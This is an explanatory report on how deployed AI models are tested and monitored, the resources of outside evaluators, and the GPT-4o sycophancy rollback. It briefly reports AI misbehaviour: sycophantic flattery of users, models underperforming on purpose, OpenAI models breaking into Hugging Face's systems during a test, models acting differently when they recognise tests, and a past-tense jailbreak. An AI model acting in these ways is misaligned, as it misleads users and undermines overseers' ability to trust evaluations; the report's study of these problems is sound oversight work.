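# Oversight of Deployed AI Models: Its Resources, the Documented Harms and the Evidence on Their Scale

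## What checks does an AI model get before and after release?

Oversight of deployed AI means trying to find and limit the harm that AI products do. The companies that build the products do most of this work. They test a model before the public can use it, decide whether to release it, and then monitor how it behaves and what people do with it. Governments and independent organisations also test some models, and laws in California and the European Union now require parts of this process.

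A *model* is the trained network. A *system* is the product that combines a model with standing instructions, filters, tools and an interface. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that have run inside it. This distinction matters for oversight because testers often examine the model, while the public uses the system. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or changing files, rather than only answering. *Deployment* means putting a model to use, either externally (by customers or the public) or internally (by the developer's own staff only).

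OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026 in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by October. The two figures cannot be added together because many people use both products and the companies count over different periods. At either company's scale, even a rare fault can affect many people. A fault that affected one in a million of OpenAI's weekly users would reach 1,200 people every week.

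### From training to release

Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they manage the risks of their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI published another in May 2026, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the steps from the first tests to incident handling and links them to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU AI Act. A Code of Practice spells out the EU act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

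The EU act also covers many other uses of AI, but its rules for these most capable models focus, like California's act, on large-scale harm. OpenAI's working definition of these risks includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The company currently recognises four categories: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. A chatbot's effect on one user's mental health does not fit easily into any of them. This framework does not require a company to test for such effects, though a company may well do so.

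Testing begins while the model is still in training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of data. In the second phase, post-training, the developer rewards answers that people or scoring programs rate highly, which teaches a chatbot to be polite and to refuse certain requests. During training, the developer's staff run *pre-release evaluations*, which are sets of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. Some evaluations measure behaviour. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, described four that OpenAI reports: whether a model complies with requests for harmful content, whether hostile prompts, or jailbreaks, get past its training, how often it makes factual errors, and which instructions it follows when they come from different sources. Other evaluations measure capability. OpenAI sorts capabilities related to cyberattacks,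 weapons and loss of control into tiers, and a model enters the second tier for weapons when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

The capability tests are proxies. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a high score does not prove that it has, so OpenAI then turns to slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert opinion and outside testing. The company also treats any one round of tests as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Where doubt remained, it has sometimes assumed the worse case. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Evaluations also miss whatever nobody thought to measure. The EU AI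 Act requires evaluations for the most capable models. California requires large developers to publish their approach to assessing catastrophic risk but lets them choose the tests.

*Red-teaming* is less scripted. People or programs try to make the model misbehave and change their approach when one fails, so they can find ways around the *safeguards* (the training, filters and account rules meant to stop harmful outputs or uses) that a fixed list of questions would miss. Developers use their own staff and outside specialists. In a submission to NIST, the US standards agency, OpenAI wrote that its red-teaming also considers "benign or expected inputs" that lead to harmful outputs. These are probably harder to find, because ordinary conversations vary endlessly and a team can try only a limited number. EU law requires red-teaming, which it calls adversarial testing, but California's act does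 not.

*Third-party evaluators* are outside bodies that test models they did not build. They include the non-profit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several kinds of work they do. For GPT-5, outside laboratories used their own methods to study deception, offensive hacking, the planning of laboratory work and the ability to work alone on long tasks. OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review the experiment, because few of them had the infrastructure to repeat it. It has also had subject experts try their own biological scenarios on a version of a model that refuses nothing and score how much the answers would help a novice.

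How much outside evaluators can find depends on their access. OpenAI has given some of them early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning, where a reader may notice that the model is underperforming on purpose. The company stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that evaluators of its o3 model received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. In return for access to confidential material, evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, which gives it a say in what the public learns. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators, and the payment doesn't depend on their results.

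Government testing has been no more public. Until UK AISI released *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. It had evaluated more than 30 models by then. Its tests cover cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the government's *AI Security Institute* factsheet (2025).

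The law requires little outside testing. The EU code calls for independent evaluators but allows exceptions. California requires large developers to disclose how far they used independent evaluators, but they may report that they used none. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and, in the meantime, has backed California bills on independent safety assessment and on standards for AI auditors.

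The developer then decides whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might change that judgement. A known danger can still be kept from the public entirely at this step, and everyone with a formal role in it works for the company or sits on its board. Neither California's act nor the EU rules require a developer to get government approval before release.

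At launch the developer publishes a *system card*, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. Outsiders can use it to check the company's reasoning and notice missing tests, but only after the model has been released. California requires a similar transparency report for new frontier models, and the EU code requires a model report. A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group of customers, to observe real use while few people face the risk. Neither California's law nor the EU code requires a staged release. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, is the least reversible choice because the developer cannot recall the copies.

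### After release

*Post-release monitoring* means watching how a deployed system behaves and how people use it. The fastest checks are live filters, usually classifiers, which are programs that score each request or answer for signs of a forbidden subject and block any that score too high. They stop obvious cases immediately but are less effective against harm that builds up over weeks of messages, none of which looks alarming alone. Other programs flag patterns across a conversation or an account. Human reviewers read some of the flagged material and decide whether to dismiss it, restrict the account or escalate the case. They can weigh context that a classifier misses, but they can read only a tiny share of what a billion people write.

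For some risks, monitoring after release is the main check, and few other checks would catch what it misses. OpenAI considers influence operations and other kinds of manipulation better suited to monitoring than to evaluation before release, and describes its approach to them as exploratory.

Companies also learn of problems from employees, users, regulators and the press. Under OpenAI's incident plan, staff assess how severe a problem is, contain it, look for the cause and determine whether the company must legally report it to a government. If an update caused the problem, the developer can restore the previous version. It can also withdraw a model entirely if the model runs on its own servers. The EU code requires monitoring after release, and both laws require reports of certain serious incidents, but neither specifies how many flagged conversations a person must read or how soon.

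### Changes without a new model

A developer can change a chatbot's behavior a great deal without renaming it or retraining the model. The developer places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of every conversation, and the model uses them in producing each answer. Adding one sentence about being supportive or staying in character can therefore alter millions of conversations within a day. The developer can also change the score at which a filter blocks a message. Raising that score means the filter stops fewer harmless messages but lets more harmful ones through.

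In post-training, each answer receives a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the model to raise its average score. If a company begins to count users' approval in that score, answers that please people will become more common on every subject, including those where the pleasing answer is false or dangerous. The model's results in mathematics or biology may hardly change, so a company that checks only capability would not notice the problem.

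An updated model does not necessarily get the same checks as a new one. OpenAI says it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that the risks have changed materially. For models under the EU Act, it commits to a new risk assessment and an updated report if the grounds for accepting the original risk no longer hold. This could happen because further training has changed the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations have raised the risk, or a serious incident has occurred. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but sees no need if capabilities have not changed materially or if a stronger model will follow in less than a month. Under these rules, an update that made a chatbot more flattering but no more capable could be released without a new report. According to OpenAI's entry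 in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, red-teaming "may" be repeated periodically or after changes to infrastructure or application code.

### Four versions of the complaint

The evidence needed to show that deployment outpaces oversight depends on what critics mean by it. They may mean that testers get too few days, that tests look for the wrong danger, that safety teams can't veto a release, or that nobody followed up on a warning.

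| The claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers lack time and money | Testers drop or shorten planned tests because of launch dates; staff and budgets lag behind releases and users | Testers finish their planned work, and extra time turns up little that is new |
| Their methods miss what matters | A model passes a full set of tests and then does serious harm through behaviour that it already had | Test results predict fairly well how often, and how, systems fail in use |
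| They lack the authority to stop a release | A release goes ahead over the documented objections of the people who tested the model | Objections lead to delays, cancellations or withdrawals |
| Warnings after release are not acted on | Company records or court findings show that staff knew of a danger and left it in place | Flags and complaints regularly lead to timely fixes, suspensions or referrals |

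The remedies also differ. Doubling a tester's budget will not make a company act on its own warnings, and a legal power to block releases achieves little if the tests cannot find the fault.

Some of this evidence is easy to misread. A short testing period proves that testers had too little time only if they left something undone. A safety team that has never stopped a launch may be powerless, or may have had no good reason to stop one. Much of the detail on ignored warnings comes from lawsuits, and a complaint contains only one side's allegations until a judge or jury rules on them or the company's own records confirm them. Harm cases also overrepresent mishandled warnings, because the warnings that staff handled well seldom reach a courtroom or a newspaper.

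A rise in reported incidents does not settle any of the four. OpenAI's weekly audience grew by a third between February and September 2026, so if use per person and risk per use had stayed the same, incidents would still have risen by about a third.

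## How much time, staff and money do the checkers have?

Four bodies outside the companies do much of the testing and supervision of advanced models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST within the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. UK AISI does similar work for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. METR is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. Together they employ roughly 500 people, based on the latest figure for each, but many of these people do legal, policy or administrative work rather than testing.

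### Budgets and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put CAISI's funding at about $15 million, because the center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

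The loan probably explains why published comparisons with Britain disagree. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, counts only the $10 million and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, uses $15 million and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

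CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year in November, though several proposals would enlarge the center. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, including $16 million for rapid testing of new models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. H.R. 9363, a House bill that would write CAISI into law, sets $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year". He had already proposed an amendment for that amount and dropped it. FedScoop attributes this to uncertainty about what CAISI would need, while Transformer's sources cite a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

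In May, House appropriators proposed cutting the budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by $160 million to about $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). This doesn't determine CAISI's own share, but a cut of that size would make it harder to follow one of IFP's suggestions, which was to move money to CAISI from elsewhere in NIST.

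IFP has also estimated the annual budget CAISI would need to carry out the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. Counting staff, computing and contracts for each task, IFP arrived at $26 million for a minimal version and $84 million for the full list. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would go to developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to running evaluations and tracking AI progress, not counting computing and support staff. The rest includes work such as international standards and liaison with industry, so testing alone would cost much less than $84 million. IFP argues for a larger CAISI, and it compared its staffing estimates with UK AISI's, so they aren't independent evidence that the British institute is the right size.

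IFP estimates that the US would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. The figure is a weak guide to how much the US needs to spend, because the two governments test many of the same models and the work doesn't grow with the size of the country paying for it.

Staff figures are less complete. UK AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In July 2026, UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If UK AISI was still about the same size then, CAISI had about 80 staff or fewer.

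The EU AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office has grown slowly since autumn 2025, when it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160.

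The two EU AI Office units that supervise AI companies most directly, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, had 71 people in August. About 40 more posts are expected during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Even if the Commission fills every post, the total will be around 110. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and the German MEP Axel Voss has called for at least 200 in the two units. The office now also supervises AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines.

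METR is much smaller, with 35 staff in August 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that it could raise the money to grow many times over, but that the real limit was the supply of qualified people. However, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes strong interest from candidates and the hiring of excellent researchers. Both can be true, since an organisation of 35 can fill its openings well and still be far too small for the work that governments and companies bring to it.

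| Checker | Money | Staff | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million in fiscal 2026, including the loan | About 80 or fewer in July 2026, inferred from Transformer's ratio | $195,200 at the top of the ordinary federal scale in 2025 |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million a year, inferred from the 2026 comparisons | About 250 in August 2025 | Above typical civil-service pay |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million, as reported in autumn 2025 | More than 140 in June 2026 | About $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed |
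| METR | Mainly donations | 35 in August 2026 | Up to $503,000 in August 2026 |

Pay is one reason the checkers struggle to hire. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. METR pays salaries close to the companies' but offers no shares. In Brussels, besides the low pay, Commission staff must be EU citizens, the Commission is under pressure to balance nationalities, and hiring takes months, during which some candidates accept other jobs. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, which partly explains why it grew faster.

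New laws could soon make the shortage worse. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual audits of AI companies and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. Members of Congress Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors.

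### Testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had just days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The report drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Some of those involved described the tests as less thorough and short of resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report.

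OpenAI had committed to retraining versions of its models for dangerous tasks, to see how far someone could adapt them for uses such as making biological weapons. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older and less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included such a result for the earlier GPT-4o but for no newer model. The Financial Times also reported a former employee's criticism that the company tested intermediate versions of a model and then released a later one.

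OpenAI disputed that faster testing meant worse testing. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. It also said that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that no common standard requires the retraining tests. Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that a program can score, but it helps less with expert judgement or with finding dangers that nobody has yet written a test for. OpenAI has since gone some way towards the retraining tests, at least for its open model gpt-oss. Before releasing that model, it trained a version to be dangerous.

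Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were still complaining. They had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several evaluators often had to share one connection to a model, with capped usage. They reached the cap quickly and could not finish large evaluations before release. More days would help these testers only if the developer also raised the cap, and raising it could relieve part of the problem without delaying a launch.

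The tests are becoming more expensive. Stronger models need longer and harder tasks, which use more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At $100,000, one flaw would cost as much as one per cent of CAISI's annual appropriation. One AI company dismissed the difficulty and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

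These accounts are credible but incomplete. Axios does not say how many testers had only days or which companies were involved, and it includes no formal reply from a developer. There appears to be no public record of how long each evaluator had with each model, so it is impossible to tell whether the typical testing time shrank between 2025 and 2026. Some outside testing is finished in time. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and gave OpenAI its report before the model's release.

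Some evaluators now doubt that the weeks before release are the best time to focus on. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do damage before release, during training or internal testing. OpenAI's models had just broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Checking models throughout training would catch more, but it would take many more staff hours than a short examination at the end, and evaluators would need access to the models that companies guard most closely.

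### What the companies spend

The companies do most of the checking themselves, so their budgets matter more than those of all four outside bodies. Outsiders know almost nothing about the companies' budgets, because no leading developer appears to publish how much it spends on safety, how many people work on it, or what share of its computing power goes to it.

Many critics say that companies spend hundreds or thousands of dollars on making AI more capable for every dollar they spend on making it safe. These figures do not appear to come from company accounts, and they depend heavily on what counts as safety. If an imaginary company spends $10 billion a year and only its $100 million testing team counts, the ratio is 99 to 1. If the company also counts $900 million spent on security, filters and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, the ratio falls to 9 to 1. That training also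 makes the product more useful, so there is no obviously correct way to split its cost between safety and capability.

Another problem with ratios that compare industry investment with charity grants and outside researchers' budgets is that they leave out the companies' own safety teams. The ratios would therefore look alarming even if those teams had plenty of money. They do give some indication of how little independent work exists.

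*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. Joe Benton had worked on one such team and was leaving it for METR. His first-hand experience makes the claim worth taking seriously, but he gives no numbers, and his account doesn't establish how large the shortfall is or whether other companies do better.

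### Access and legal power

A larger budget alone would not have given CAISI more say over which models reached the public in 2026. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral both to the government's use of export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to its decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic models days before they went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. But the decision came out of a contest among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Neither they nor the companies had any legal duty to listen to CAISI.

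Its position has also been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Fall took over and resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. By October the center had a new official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the move will let politics shape the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

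The public also sees less of CAISI's work than it did. In a letter released on June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised reports that officials had ordered the center to stop publishing its assessments of advanced models, and he asked the White House to allow publication where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Earlier that month, an executive order had directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

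Publication did not stop completely, although ABC News described it in November as having stopped. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Wall Street Journal reported the order.

H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a stronger legal basis and a little more money. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that this would let it do much the same work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have CAISI license independent auditors and require the largest AI companies to hire one, though the companies could still ignore the auditor's recommendations.

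Like CAISI, UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but Transformer judges it to have more influence within its government than CAISI has in Washington. It works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models directly, including by examining source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine for withholding information or access is smaller, up to 1 per cent or €7.5 million. But Christoph considers the office significantly under-resourced for the work of reading documents and running evaluations, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators smaller still.

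METR and other private evaluators can see only what companies agree to show them. "You have to stay on their good side," former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, attributing the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. METR states on its website that it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies for evaluations, research and engineering. That credit would be expensive to replace, so refusing donations does not make METR fully independent of the companies.

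Access improved in the autumn of 2026. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to remove sensitive material from what they published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

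On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The company presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact between AI companies and the administration. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September.

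## Why do tests before release miss harms that appear in use?

More testers and longer tests help only if someone looks for the right fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them much more than the old one. Most of the company's checks had gone well, but it had to withdraw the update within days. It then published two accounts of what went wrong. Both are the company's own version of events, but in them it describes the checks step by step and admits several mistakes.

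### The GPT-4o update

Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for this fault, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

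The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, fresher training data and adjustments to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

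An example with invented numbers shows how training can come to favour flattery without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' approval gives the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If approval makes up 30 per cent of the total, the flattering answer scores 6.9 and the honest one 6.8, so training favours the flattering answer. OpenAI has not said what weights it used, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

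Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. But the test measured approval through ratings, preferences and usage patterns, much the same kind of data that had helped to cause the fault, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.

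OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

Expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to catching the fault. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on good quantitative results instead of these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

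Neither account mentions a shortened test or a lack of staff, so the episode supports the complaint about methods better than the complaint about time. It also shows that a tester's unease had little influence when no score supported it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

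OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in behaviour, including deception and unreliable answers, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would act on human judgement of these faults even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

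### Did later models flatter people less?

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, scored better on sycophancy. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a test of sycophancy, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. Some improvement was likely because OpenAI had used a score for sycophancy as a reward in training, and the test was similar. OpenAI's early measurements in real use are stronger evidence, and they showed that sycophantic answers became 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

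*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of ChatGPT's public interface, also found that GPT-5 flattered less and pushed back more than GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply. The audit included two rounds of tests on GPT-5 through the API, two months apart, and the results reversed between them. A single test at launch may therefore be a poor guide to how a product will behave later in the year.

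Progress in reducing sycophancy has been uneven across the industry. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, so 3.0 only reversed the small deterioration in 2.5. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports scores from Anthropic's own audits, which improved slightly from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy.

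*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations of several turns and found that they were often sycophantic. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model but also made their replies colder. On conversations designed to detect coldness, the failure rate rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that tests only for sycophancy could add such an instruction without noticing that it had made the model colder.

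The amount of harm that ordinary sycophancy does is also uncertain. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Users seem to have learned something from its advice despite the slant. Users also found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that more flattery does not always win more approval. However, these were brief exchanges about set tasks, so they are weak evidence about someone in a crisis who talks to a chatbot for weeks.

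### The evaluation gap

The GPT-4o update is one example of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap", which means that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Some tests don't measure the ability they are meant to, because a model can find a shortcut to the right answer. Others measure it correctly but under conditions that differ from real use. Testers also can't think of every way people will use a product. For example, researchers have got past some models' refusals just by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense.

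Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that closely resembles the GPT-4o case. Researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about the same as the originals on standard benchmarks.

Changing the form of a test can also change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A model can also do well on average but badly on particular subjects. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The rate was 38 per cent in conversations about spirituality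 and 25 per cent in those about relationships. Testers who rarely ask about either subject would see less sycophancy than many users do.

Companies may also misjudge what people use a product for. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

Conversations with a chatbot can last for hours, but many tests consist of one question and one answer, so they miss failures that appear only later in a conversation. In August 2025, after several cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of a model's safety training may weaken as messages accumulate. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline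 when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

Longer tests can find this fault, and OpenAI has since used them. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a GPT-5 update launched in October 2025, and reported that responses that fell short of its desired behaviour became 65 to 80 per cent less common. It also reported that the updated model was more than 95 per cent reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That is a large improvement if it carries over to real use, but up to one in 20 of the difficult cases could still go wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further measures to detect risk that builds up over time.

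### Why small tests miss rare failures

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery quickly because it was common. A much larger test can miss a rare failure. If a model failed once in every 100,000 conversations, for example, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance (0.99999^10,000) of missing the failure. If the public held a million conversations a day with the model, about ten a day would fail.

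| Conversations in the test (illustrative) | Failures expected | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Below 0.01 per cent |

Tests before release can miss harms that are rare in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, used automated graders to look for misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. It found that about 3.7 in every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 answers has about a 69 per cent chance of containing no such case.

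This calculation assumes that testers choose conversations at random, and they usually don't. Red-teamers try to make the model fail, and companies collect prompts that made earlier models fail. A few hundred well-chosen prompts can expose a failure that a million ordinary ones would miss. But testers have to find the right prompts, and the results give little idea of how often the failure will happen in use. OpenAI's set of difficult prompts about extremism produced no unsafe answers from either GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. In real use, the rate of such answers was very low for both models, but it rose from 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, an increase the test did not detect.

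### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if a model recognises it and behaves differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

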